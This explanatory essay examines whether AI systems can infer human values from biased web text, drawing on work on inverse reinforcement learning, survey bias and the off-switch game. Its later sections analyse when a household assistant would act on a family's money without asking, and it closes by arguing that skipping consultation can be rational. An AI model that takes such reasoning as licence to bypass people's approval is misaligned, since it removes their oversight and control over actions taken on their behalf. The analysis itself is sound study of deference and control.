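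Santurkar and colleagues found that prompting models to answer like a particular group did not remove the mismatch with that group's opinions. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) suggests that the result depends on how much the designer already knows about the people. The researchers built detailed personas from anonymised public records of behaviour and had models answer survey questions as those personas. When the records came from outside the survey's subject, the personas rarely did better than a few basic demographic facts, largely because they described a different population. Assigning the personas to the right demographic groups made the answers much more accurate. Personas built from people's earlier survey answers predicted answers to new questions better as the number of earlier answers grew.

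This partly supports the argument, because the models could use accurate information about people when they had it. But an assistant that has just met a family has no history of the family's answers, and web text won't provide one.

A simulated sample can also get the totals right and the individuals wrong. Suppose that 46 of 100 families would be glad of the gift to charity, and a model also says that 46 would, but chooses them at random. Its total is perfect, yet it is right about any particular family only about half the time:

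0.46 × 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.54 ≈ 50%

The title of *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) describes a failure of this kind. The paper also warns that simulated samples can flatten or caricature groups. Demographic details can't fully prevent this, because people of the same age, sex and education still disagree. Hu and Collier measured how much such details explain, and *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites their measurements as a critical finding about the method's limits.

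Describing a person to a model may even introduce a new bias. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites earlier findings that assigning a persona can amplify stereotypes. A model that has read more text about elderly widows than by them may answer as other people imagine elderly widows would. That answer could be a good prediction of how a web page would portray an elderly widow and still be wrong about what a real one wants.

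### Latent variables

The third step of the argument assumes that a model that predicts well will also get the hidden causes right. Statisticians call a hidden cause a latent variable, a quantity that a model uses to explain its data but that nobody observes directly. The gift's value to the family, θ, is a latent variable. The family's posts, its payments and what it says to the assistant are all observable.

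Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* explains why a model can predict the observable variables well without recovering the latent ones. Training adjusts the model to predict the data as well as possible. If some setting of the model matches the process that produced the data, training will find it, given enough data and some technical conditions, and the latent variables will have the right values. If no setting matches, training still finds the one that predicts best, but its latent variables may be wrong.

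Steinhardt's example is a learner that infers people's tastes from the drinks they buy. People prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the learner has no record of the temperature. It may attribute the preference to something else that coincides with warm weather, such as the shop's longer summer hours. It may also infer that people's tastes are weaker or more erratic than they are. Its predictions could be good all summer and then fail when the shop keeps its longer hours into the winter.

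The audience for a post can have the same role as the temperature. If praise for charity rises whenever neighbours are reading, a learner with no record of the readers will attribute the praise to something else, most simply to a love of charity. A language model often has an advantage over the learner in the shop because the text contains clues about the readers, such as the name of the site or the tone of the thread. These clues make it possible to infer the right latent variable, but they don't guarantee that the model will do so.

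### Alice's task and the hundred days

Steinhardt and Evans give two examples of learners that infer the wrong values from behaviour. In one, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works or relaxes. Doing the work lowers her well-being by 1 unit, and finishing brings a reward R, minus a tiny amount that grows with each day of delay. After the deadline she gets nothing.

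A perfectly rational Alice would do the task on the first day if R were worth the effort, and otherwise never. A learner that assumes she is rational, apart from some random noise, therefore treats each day of relaxing as more evidence that R is less than 1. After six days it is very confident that she doesn't care about the task. But Alice does care, and she finishes on the last possible day. The learner then attributes all her behaviour to noise, and after nine days of observation its estimate of R is about where it started.

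Steinhardt and Evans ran a second learner on the same data. It allowed that Alice might give extra weight to the present, like the woman in the earlier example who plans to invest and then backs out. This learner never became confident that Alice didn't care.

The first learner failed because it had no concept of procrastination. A language model does not have this problem, because many students complain online about leaving an essay until the last night. A model trained on web text would probably expect Alice to finish late, so the argument that prediction corrects bias looks right in this example.

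The other example is harder to answer. A person spends 99 days on dull work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that models her as simply enjoying dull work will predict her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A learner that represents her goal perfectly will be right every time, but one that has the goal right and mispredicts two of the days will score 98%. Training that rewards only correct predictions would favour the first learner over the last, even though the first is wrong about what she wants.

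Steinhardt and Evans consider the reply that a learner that understood a person's goal would also predict finer details of her behavior, such as which dull tasks she picks. They call this reasonable but warn that language technology once developed differently. Linguists believe that sentences have a branching structure, yet the models that best predicted the next word treated a sentence as a simple chain. Later studies cited by Andreas weaken this warning somewhat, because better prediction eventually led language models to represent grammatical structure, although nobody had trained them to.

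Grammar, however, affects almost every sentence, while whether someone's praise of charity is sincere may affect one in a thousand, so learning to judge sincerity reduces a model's overall error only slightly. Very large models do learn rare facts, so that small reduction may be enough. Still, low error on text as a whole is weak evidence that a model has learned to tell sincere praise from insincere praise.

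### When every prediction is right

Steinhardt's proposed remedy is to judge a model by its predictions in many different situations, including ones that haven't occurred. For example, if somebody offered the woman a shortcut to her goal on day 50, she would take it, while someone who loved dull work would carry on. Web text naturally provides some of this variety, since people write about money under their own names, anonymously, to friends and in court.

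A commenter on Steinhardt's post goes further and argues that a capable learner would treat human values as a research project. If one model of people fitted badly, the learner would try others until one appeared to fit. This is perhaps the best defence of the third step, because it doesn't require today's models to be good enough already. The argument works well for Alice, because her last-minute effort is obvious evidence against the simple theory.

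Testing theories by their predictions works less well for Bob, a long-term smoker in another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples. Bob would keep smoking even if a treatment could reliably help him stop, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or thinks he would relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour accurately in many situations, so a learner that tests theories this way is unlikely to reject it. Yet most people who know something about addiction would hesitate to say that he values smoking, and would not want an assistant to offer him cigarettes. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that predicting people's actions is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning their values.

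### Separating values from irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns what the person wants into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's good sense, biases and bad habits. If π is the behaviour, then

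p(R) = π

An observer sees the behaviour π and has to infer both the planner p and the reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. For example, a family that never gives to charity may want to keep its money and plan well. It may instead long to give but always do the opposite of what it wants, or it may want nothing and act purely out of habit. The family's bank statements fit all three explanations.

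Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest account doesn't help. They measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Changing "wants to keep its money and plans well" into "wants to give and does the opposite" takes little more than two minus signs, one on the reward function and one on the planner, so the two accounts are about equally simple. Some absurd accounts, such as the one in which the family wants nothing, are among the simplest.

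They also argue, without proof, that the account people would find reasonable is more complicated because it has to specify the size of each human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those shoppers would have to include that difference.

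The proof assumes that the observer can already predict the person perfectly, so better prediction can't solve the problem. The observer needs a normative assumption, which is a belief about what people are likely to want or what counts as sensible behaviour that doesn't come from observation alone.

To learn from what people write about their own and other people's mistakes, a learner has to assume that they are mostly sincere. Bob may write that he hates smoking and wishes he had never started. In formal terms, writing this is also behaviour, and a strange enough planner could make Bob write the opposite of what he wants, just as it could make him smoke against his wishes.

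That is a modest assumption, and few people would object to it. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a few minimal assumptions, together with enough data, will make it possible to infer what people want from what they do. People must share some such assumptions, because they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. A language model that has absorbed those shared judgements is unlikely to conclude that a family always does the opposite of what it wants, so the theorem is a poor guide to the mistakes the model will make.

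The remaining disputes are between reasonable accounts, such as whether the family that says it gives $50 a month but gives $10 is exaggerating or forgetting. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that such judgements vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. A model trained on the web learns many conflicting sets of normative assumptions, but learning them all does not determine which it should apply to this family.

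### Small errors in the behavioural model

A designer can't learn the planner from behaviour alone, but could assume one that is roughly right. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how accurate the assumption has to be for idealised learners with unlimited data. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour.

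A learner that assumes people always choose the best action can't tolerate any error in that assumption. One that assumes a noisy expert can still identify the person's best courses of action if the person takes the best action more often than any other and takes every action sometimes. But it is sure to rank all courses of action correctly only if its one mistake is about how noisy the person is. Neither kind of learner can tolerate a mistake about how much the person discounts the future or about what the person's actions lead to.

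*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a slightly wrong discount rate can give a very wrong answer, contrary to what Skalse and Abate supposed when they wrote their previous paper. They measured the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank every course of action the same way. Any error in the discount rate, however small, can produce a distance of about 0.5, at which the two functions have almost nothing in common.

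A loan can illustrate how this happens. Suppose that a man values money a year from now at 90% of its value today. He won't care whether he borrows $900,000 now and repays $1,000,000 next year. A learner that assumes 91% will calculate that the loan costs him

0.91 × $1,000,000 − $900,000 = $10,000

The man seems just as happy with the loan as without it, so the learner will infer that he gets $10,000 worth of pleasure from being in debt. With a $900 loan, the imaginary pleasure would be worth only $10. If the sums are large enough, an error of one percentage point can therefore make this pleasure outweigh everything else he cares about.

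Skalse and Abate also found that a tiny error in the observed behaviour can produce an even greater distance. In some of these cases, the learner's mistake would do little harm. For example, a family that very slightly prefers giving behaves almost exactly like one that very slightly prefers keeping its money, so a learner can easily confuse the two, even though Skalse and Abate's measure counts them as opposites.

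All these results concern what a learner can guarantee, so they don't show how often large errors occur. Skalse and Abate note that a designer might avoid some of these errors by restricting the learner to a smaller set of reward functions, as long as that set includes the true one. A prior drawn from text has a similar effect because it makes most reward functions very unlikely. But if the text is biased, the true reward function may be among the unlikely ones.

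A language model in training doesn't infer an explicit reward function from anyone's behaviour, so the theorems don't apply to it directly. They become relevant when a designer uses the model's predictions of what families do to infer what they want. The designer could instead ask the model what the family wants, but the answer would depend on whom the model was imitating.

### Choosing which speaker to consult

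Even if the first three steps of the argument succeed, and a model represents exactly how much people exaggerate in front of their neighbours, a designer still has to get a value prior out of it. Andreas points out that a model trained on many authors who disagree has no single set of beliefs. In his encyclopedia example, beliefs could be attributed to an A author or a B author, but not to the model as a whole. Such a model should likewise have no single set of values.

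He also describes an experiment that shows how much the choice of speaker can matter. Lin and colleagues wrote questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, language models gave truthful answers about 38% of the time, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. When the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought carefully, the figure rose to 58%. With a prompt containing conspiracy theories, it fell below 20%. None of the prompts gave away the answers, so the models already had information that they didn't use with the ordinary prompt. These models are old, but a newer model can also learn that a common belief is false and still repeat it when the prompt calls for the common answer.

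Lin and colleagues could tell that Professor Smith was the better speaker because they knew the right answers. A designer who wants to know what families value has no list of right answers to check against. If the designer asks how much a family like this one would be glad to give each month, a model that predicts every speaker perfectly could answer $50 as a neighbour posting under her own name, $10 as an anonymous diarist, and $25 as an economist who halves the neighbour's figure.

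The diarist has no neighbours to impress, but she may be writing on the evening after an unexpected bill. The economist corrects for exaggeration, but uses an average taken from other people. The average of the three answers is about $28, which depends entirely on which speakers the designer happened to include. Testing the model against real payments would show only which speaker best predicts what families pay.

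Choosing a speaker is therefore a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and a designer can make it without noticing. A designer who asks the model whether families would be glad to give to charity, without specifying a speaker, has chosen whichever speaker usually answers that question on the web.

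## Why more biased text makes a learner more certain

The learner also has to estimate how reliable the answer is, whichever speaker a designer consults. More biased text leaves the error about the same but keeps reducing the uncertainty that the learner calculates.

### Meng's identity

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Xiao-Li Meng (2018) derived an exact formula for how the size and bias of a dataset combine. Suppose a dataset includes n people from a population of N. Let Y be 1 for a person who would be glad to see part of their income go to charity and 0 for anyone else. Let R be 1 for a person in the data and 0 for anyone else, so the average of R across the population is the fraction f = n/N.

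The average of Y among the people in the data equals the population average of R × Y divided by f. Subtracting the true average of Y gives the error:

error = [avg(R × Y) − f × avg(Y)] / f

The part in brackets is the covariance of R and Y, which equals their correlation, ρ, multiplied by their two standard deviations. R has a standard deviation of √(f(1 − f)), as any yes-or-no quantity does. If σ is the standard deviation of Y, the formula simplifies to

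error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the whole population between being in the data and holding the view. It is zero if people who hold the view are exactly as likely to be in the data as people who don't. The square root depends on how much of the population is missing from the data. σ measures how much people differ, which matters because one person's answer would be enough if everybody agreed. The formula is pure algebra, so it holds for any dataset in which the recorded answers are true.

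Suppose that one billion of the world's 8 billion people write on the web, that 46% of all people would be glad of the gift, and that ρ is 0.05. Then σ is about 0.5, and the error is

0.05 × √7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.066

or 6.6 percentage points. The learner will find that 52.6% of writers are in favour and take a minority for a majority. A correlation of 0.05 sounds negligible, and here it means only that 14% of the people in favour write, compared with 11% of the others. But a learner that took the billion writers for a random sample would calculate a margin of error of about 0.003 points, which is more than 2,000 times smaller than the actual error.

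The effective sample size expresses the same loss as a number of people. A simple random sample of m people has a typical error of σ/√m. Setting this equal to the error in Meng's formula gives

m = n/(N − n) × 1/ρ² = 1/7 × 400 ≈ 57

The billion writers are therefore worth about 57 people picked at random. (Statisticians also use an older effective sample size, like the figure of 16 for the forum where ten members wrote most of the text. As *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes, the older measure ignores selection bias.)

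Covering more of the population helps less than one might expect. Harvard's *2 early vaccination surveys worse than worthless thanks to ‘big data paradox’* recounts how a visiting Census official asked Meng and other statisticians to choose between a representative 5% of a population and tax records that covered 80% of it but might not be representative. They chose the 5%. If the correlation between being in the records and the quantity being measured were 0.05, the 80% would give an estimate only about as accurate as a random sample of 1,600 people.

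The next table shows how the learner's confidence changes as text accumulates. It assumes that people in favour are always 1.3 times as likely to write as the others, so the estimated support is 52.6% regardless of the amount of text. The last two columns show what the learner would calculate if it treated the writers as a random sample.

| Writers | Margin of error | Probability that most people are in favour |
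|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 70% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 95% |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | over 99.9999% |
| 1 billion | 0.003 points | practically 100% |

With 100 writers, the learner's range runs from 43% to 62% and includes the true value, 46%. With 1,000 writers, the range is narrower and excludes it. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

The example gives each writer one vote, but a learner that counts text gives more weight to people who write more. If the people in favour also wrote 50% more words each, they would supply 62.5% of the text. The error would be 16.5 percentage points, and the billion writers would give an estimate about as accurate as a random sample of nine people. If the others wrote more, the error from who writes and the error from how much they write would partly cancel. The example also assumes that everybody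 accurately reports what they want, so exaggeration would be a further source of error.

### The vaccine surveys

Researchers can calculate ρ only if they know the truth, which they seldom do for opinions. COVID-19 vaccination was a rare case where they could, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled counts of the doses. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared those counts with three surveys that asked American adults about vaccination between January and May 2021. Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook ran the largest, which received about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey received about 75,000 every two weeks. The third, by the news outlet Axios and the polling company Ipsos, had about 1,000 respondents each time.

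In May, the Facebook survey estimated that 70% of adults had received a first vaccine dose, 17 points above the CDC's figure of 53%. Household Pulse was 14 points too high. The CDC's figures could be somewhat wrong, but even if they were off by 5%, the two surveys would still be at least 14 and 11 points too high. In April, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses estimated the national rate less accurately than a random sample of 10 people would. By May, Household Pulse's effective sample size was less than 1% of its actual size. The Axios–Ipsos survey was only 4.2 points too high in mid-May, and its 95% ranges included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

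Being small did not make the Axios–Ipsos survey accurate, since two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the true rate. Ipsos had recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets to people without Internet access at home. Its question was also worded differently, which may have affected the result.

The Facebook survey underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 percentage points and did not adjust for this. Household Pulse adjusted for education and race but still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points. Similarly, a designer who weights each language or social group correctly could still have a large error, because the people in a group who write may differ from those who don't.

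The same Facebook survey was even less accurate in India. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) found in *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* that it was typically off by 39 percentage points, so about 25,000 weekly responses were only as informative as a random sample of two people. A telephone survey of about 2,700 people, designed to be representative, had a smaller error of 16 points but was still only as informative as a random sample of nine.

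Judging by these cases, a correlation of 0.05 is plausible for web text, although the surveys' own correlations were much smaller. Yang and colleagues measured about 0.008 for the American Facebook survey, and Meng estimated −0.005 for support for Donald Trump in a large 2016 election survey. But when a dataset contains a tiny fraction of the population, being in it can't correlate strongly with anything. The relative chance of being counted is easier to compare. If people answered truthfully, the Facebook survey's result of 70% instead of 53% means that vaccinated people counted for about twice as much as unvaccinated ones. In a dataset covering one eighth of a population, that imbalance would produce a correlation of about 0.13, and the milder one in the election survey would produce about 0.02. We can't check the 0.05 against an official count, though, because nobody counts the families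 who would be glad to give.

### Levels and comparisons

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who designed and ran the Facebook survey, defended it in *Big data, big problems*. They agreed that it overestimated vaccination, but pointed out that its purpose was to detect changes and compare places. They calculated that a random sample would need nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as their survey did on one of its worst dates, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. Yang and colleagues found something similar for changes over time. The Indian responses that were as accurate as a random sample of two people for estimating the vaccination rate were as accurate as a random sample of about 1,900 for estimating how much it had risen since the week before.

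If a survey is 15 points too high in both weeks, subtracting one week's figure from the other's removes the error. Bradley and colleagues object that the error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the big surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Both findings can be right, because an error that grows over four months may hardly change in one week.

A value learner could therefore trust web text more on whether people prefer giving to a hospice or to a museum than on how much they want to give to either. This comparison is reliable only if people exaggerate equally about both. A comparison between a charitable gift and a new sofa would be unreliable if people overstate their enthusiasm more for public goods than for private ones, as List and Gallet's data suggested. A comparison also wouldn't tell the household assistant what it has to know, which is whether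 θ is above or below zero.

### Bayesian updating without a true hypothesis

A learner that uses Bayes' rule can still become more certain of a wrong answer if its observation model leaves out the bias. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 families would be glad of the gift, but silence and politeness made 79% of their posts favourable. Suppose the assistant starts with equal probabilities that the share of glad families is 40%, 60% or 80%, and assumes that posts mirror opinions. After ten posts, eight of them favourable, it gives the 80% share a probability of about 70% and the correct share, 40%, a probability of about 2.5%. After 100 posts, 79 of them favourable, it gives the 80% share a probability of more than 99.9% and the correct share a probability of less than one in 50 trillion.

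The assistant's list included the number 40%, but not in combination with families who keep quiet or say what their neighbours expect. The assistant can't detect the problem by looking for a poor fit, because the hypothesis it settles on predicts the posts almost perfectly.

Statisticians have proved general results of this kind. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions a learner's belief ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses even though none of them is true. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed for a broad class of models that belief gathers near the available hypotheses closest to the truth, meaning those that give the data the highest probability on average. If one hypothesis is closest, a learner can become as sure of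 it as it would be of a true one.

The width of the belief can also be wrong. In *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (2012), Kleijn and van der Vaart describe a learner that estimates an average but assumes the wrong amount of scatter in the data. If the real scatter is three times what it assumes, its 95% range will contain the true average only about 49% of the time, however much data it has. If the real scatter is much smaller than it assumes, the range will be wider than necessary. Even a range of the correct width would cover only the closest available hypothesis, which is nearly 40 points from the truth in the charity example.

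Sometimes a learner doesn't find the closest hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated data in which a coin toss decided how each point was generated. On heads, x was a random number between −1 and 1, and y was random noise around zero. On tails, both were exactly zero. The best available description was a flat line at zero, and the learner gave it a substantial prior probability. But as the learner saw more points, it favored more and more complicated curves, which predicted new points badly.

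The learner went wrong because it assumed equal noise at every point, when some points had none. When Grünwald and van Ommen made the noise equal, ordinary Bayesian updating worked very well. In a variant with a single large model, the learner eventually recovered, but needed vastly more data than it would have if its assumption had been true. Web text also mixes stock phrases, which hardly vary, with writing that varies a lot, so a similar failure is conceivable. Grünwald and van Ommen say that whether it happens with real-world data needs further study.

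### Whether language models become too certain

Language models don't update by Bayes' rule, so these theorems apply to them only by analogy. If 79% of the posts in a model's training text praise giving, the model will learn to produce praise about 79% of the time, and more similar posts will bring it closer to 79%. This figure describes the posts, and the model may have no estimate of how far they are from what families want.

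Even a learner that was sure that exactly 52.6% of families would be glad of the gift should be almost undecided about any one of them. It would become confident about a particular family only if it wrongly assumed that similar families hardly differ. Several recent experiments suggest that language models make this mistake.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) simulated 14,000 respondents, each with the attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey, and compared the simulated and real answers to 15 attitude questions. The attributes explained about 19% of the variation in the real answers. In the simulated answers, they explained an amount of variation equal to 47% of the real total with GPT-5-mini and 62% with Gemini. Leaving out the three most influential attributes removed about half of that amount.

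*When Synthetic Users Fail* found the same fault in four models, ranging from a fairly small one to a frontier model, using both American and international surveys. When tested on picking out groups to target, the models made the gaps between groups two to four times as wide as they really were. Suppose that 70% of families in one group and 30% in another would welcome the gift. A model that doubled the gap would put the figures at 90% and 10%. An assistant that placed a family in the first group would then be 90% sure that the family would welcome the gift, when it should be 70% sure.

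Other results conflict with this. In the cultural comparison described earlier, the models' answers for different countries were too similar, so whether models exaggerate or flatten differences may depend on how researchers ask. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) compared answers from several families of models with a representative survey in Chile. The simulated answers to questions about trust were more than 90% accurate, though accuracy varied considerably between questions.

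However, a model can be highly accurate and still vary too little in its answers. If 90% of people distrust an institution, a model that always answers "distrust" will be right 90% of the time with no variation. González-Bustamante and colleagues call for further tests of how the answers are distributed. The experiments with personas are therefore better evidence on this point, but they tested finished models, so they don't show that more training text made the models too sure.

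### When text would leave a learner uncertain

A learner can read a lot of biased text and stay uncertain if it allows for how the text reached it. Meng points out that nobody can estimate ρ from a dataset alone, because everyone in the dataset has R = 1 and there is nobody to compare them with. Such a learner therefore treats ρ as unknown. Suppose its uncertainty about ρ is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. If 52.6% of a billion writers are in favour, its estimate of the share of the population in favour has a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points. It will then be about 65% sure that most people are in favour, instead of practically certain, and another billion posts by the same people would not change this.

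The standard deviation of 0.05 needs a source, and Meng suggests borrowing from similar datasets where the true values later became known, such as past elections. According to Harvard, Kuriwaki and Isakov correctly predicted that polls for the 2020 presidential election would be overconfident, even though pollsters had changed their methods after 2016. For values, the closest equivalent may be the experiments on hypothetical bias, though these cover only people who agreed to take part.

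A learner will also stay uncertain if it considers several explanations that fit equally well. Berk showed that belief can remain spread over more than one hypothesis and may never settle. By contrast, a learner that watched the family say $50 a month and give $10 would become sure that the family exaggerates if it had never considered forgetting. Its confidence would come as much from having considered so few explanations as from the evidence.

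A language model has probably read about biased samples and can explain them when asked. That knowledge protects the family only if the model also widens its estimate of what they want. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked a model for plausible ranges, the ranges it gave were far too narrow, even for train fares and beer.

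## How a confident prior weakens the reason to defer

A learner that is too sure of its estimate has less reason to check it with the people it serves. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out how this reason depends on the learner's uncertainty. They started from the worry that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. But a machine that works for a person's goals, and isn't sure what they are, has a reason to leave the switch alone, because if the person reaches for it, the machine was probably about to do something the person would regret.

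### The machine's three choices

The game is about one action, which is worth θ to the person. The person knows θ, while the machine has only a belief about it, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The machine can do one of three things:

- act at once, which gives the person θ
- announce the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it, which gives them θ, or switch the machine off, which gives them 0
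- switch itself off, which also gives them 0

For the household assistant, these choices are to send the money to charity, ask the family first, or drop the idea. It can make the first choice by disabling an off switch or just by sending the money without asking, so the game covers everyday decisions as well as dramatic ones.

If the machine doesn't wait, its best policy is to act when μ is positive and drop the idea when μ is negative. It expects this to be worth μ or 0, whichever is larger. Let q(θ) be the probability that the person allows an action worth θ to them. The incentive to wait is then

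Δ = E[q(θ) × θ] − max(μ, 0)

where E is an average over the machine's belief. The machine should wait if Δ is positive. The true value of θ appears nowhere in this formula, so a machine with a wrong belief can calculate Δ perfectly and still make the wrong choice.

### A person who always decides correctly

The first theorem concerns a perfectly rational person, who allows every action that is good for them and stops every bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is then never negative, however confident the machine is. It is above zero whenever the machine gives some probability to both good and bad values of θ. If the person allows the action, waiting has cost nothing, and if the person stops it, they have avoided a loss. When μ is positive, the incentive equals the loss that the machine expects the person to prevent:

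Δ = P(θ < 0) × (average loss when θ < 0)

Suppose the assistant's belief about θ, the gift's value to the family, is a bell curve centred on $10. If the standard deviation is $20, the assistant sees a 31% chance that the family will regret the gift, with an average loss of $12.80 if they do, so asking first is worth about $3.96. If the standard deviation is $5, the chance of regret is 2.3% and the average loss is $1.87, so asking is worth about 4 cents. Reducing the standard deviation to a quarter of its size therefore reduces the incentive to ask by a factor of more than ninety.

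The theorem still holds at 4 cents, but only because asking is free in the game. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, note that Freedman and Gleave had already shown that the main results need this assumption. In a real household, a parent has to read and answer the message. If that takes 25 cents' worth of their time, the assistant with the wide belief still expects asking to leave the family $3.71 better off, but the one with the narrow belief expects it to leave them 21 cents worse off, so it sends the money without asking. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, prove that a machine with no uncertainty never waits if communication has any cost, even when the person is perfectly rational.

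A belief centred too far from zero can also weaken the incentive to ask. With the standard deviation still at 2, moving the centre from +1 to +3 cuts the value of asking from $3.96 to about 59 cents. Text that exaggerates how much families like giving therefore weakens the reason to ask even if it leaves the learner just as uncertain.

The arithmetic is the same for a belief centred below zero, except that the machine drops the idea instead of acting on it. If the assistant were confident that the family wouldn't want to pay more for the grandmother's care, it would never suggest it. If that belief were wrong, the family might not find out, because nothing would happen for them to object to.

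### A person who sometimes decides wrongly

Real people refuse things they would have liked and agree to things they regret. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car should drive there safely, and it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. To study less extreme cases, they model the person as a noisy expert:

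q(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ/β))

β measures how error-prone the person is. At β = 1, a family allows a gift worth +1 to them 73% of the time and a gift worth −1 to them 27% of the time. At θ = 3 they allow it 95% of the time. As β falls towards zero, the person becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows, their decisions become coin tosses.

For a bell-shaped belief, the second theorem splits the incentive into two parts:

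Δ = σ² × E[q′(θ)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here σ² is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The slope q′(θ) is how fast the chance of approval rises as the action becomes more valuable to the person, so its average measures how well the person's decisions follow their interests. The size of the mean, |μ|, is how much the machine expects to gain by following its own best guess, and P(correction) is the probability that the person overrules that guess. The second part is therefore what the machine would expect to lose if the person pressed the switch at random, and the first part is the gain it expects because the person presses it for a reason.

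If θ follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the value of deferring, which is the average of q(θ) × θ, equals μ × E[q(θ)] + σ² × E[q′(θ)]. When μ is positive, acting at once is worth μ. Subtracting this from the value of deferring gives the incentive to defer, which is σ² × E[q′(θ)] minus μ times the probability that the person refuses. The variance multiplies only the first term, which is why a narrow belief weakens the incentive so much.

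The next table gives both parts for the household assistant, with the mean at +1 throughout. The figures are rounded.

| Family | Standard deviation | Variance × responsiveness | Mean × P(correction) | Incentive to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always decides correctly | 2 | 0.704 | 0.309 | +0.396 |
| Always decides correctly | 0.5 | 0.027 | 0.023 | +0.004 |
| Sometimes wrong (β = 1) | 2 | 0.562 | 0.352 | +0.210 |
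| Sometimes wrong (β = 1) | 0.5 | 0.048 | 0.279 | −0.231 |

With the wide belief, the assistant asks the family even though it expects them to make mistakes. With the narrow belief, it expects asking to cost the family $2.31, so it sends the money without asking, even if asking takes no time. For this family, the assistant has an incentive to ask only when the standard deviation of its belief is above about 1.4.

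The sign of Δ also shows whether a refusal would change the assistant's mind. If the family said no, the assistant with the wide belief would lower its estimate of the gift's value from +1 to about −0.60, so asking would have been worthwhile. The assistant with the narrow belief would lower its estimate only to +0.83. It would still expect the gift to benefit the family, so by its calculation asking could only prevent that benefit.

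How error-prone a family looks depends partly on the questions it is asked. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that people will look irrational to a machine if they have to choose between options they can't compare. A family that can't weigh a charity against a grandmother may choose one this month and the other next month. The assistant would mistake this for carelessness, raise its estimate of β, and have less reason to ask the following month.

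*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that a machine might not defer because it may not value learning or because it may not be certain to learn what people actually prefer. The second reason could apply to a learner trained on text about hypothetical bias. That text shows that people's answers are often unreliable, so the learner could give the family's answer less weight while staying just as confident in its own estimate.

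The numbers in the table depend on a bell-shaped belief and on one pattern of mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) dropped both assumptions in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* and showed that, for any belief, five numbers determine whether the machine should wait. These are the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the probability that the person decides correctly in each case. A machine that would otherwise act should wait if the losses the person would prevent outweigh the gains the person would wrongly turn down. A machine that would otherwise drop the idea should wait if the gains the person would approve outweigh the losses the person would approve by mistake.

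When the gain and the loss are the same size, and the person is equally reliable in both cases, a machine that favours acting should wait only if the person is more likely to be right than it is. If a family judges such gifts correctly 80% of the time, an assistant that is 70% sure the family would welcome the gift should ask, but one that is 90% sure should not. In the earlier example, a model that doubled the gap between two groups of families gave 90% when the right figure was 70%, so the exaggeration alone would have stopped the assistant from asking.

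### When the confidence is justified

The same arithmetic is harmless if the prior is right. Suppose the assistant serves many families, and the value of the gift to them follows a bell curve centred on +1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Only 2.3% of them would regret the gift, but with β = 1 about 28% would refuse it if asked. Asking everyone would leave the families $2.31 worse off on average than sending the money without asking, so the assistant would be right not to ask, just as the car is right not to consult the toddler.

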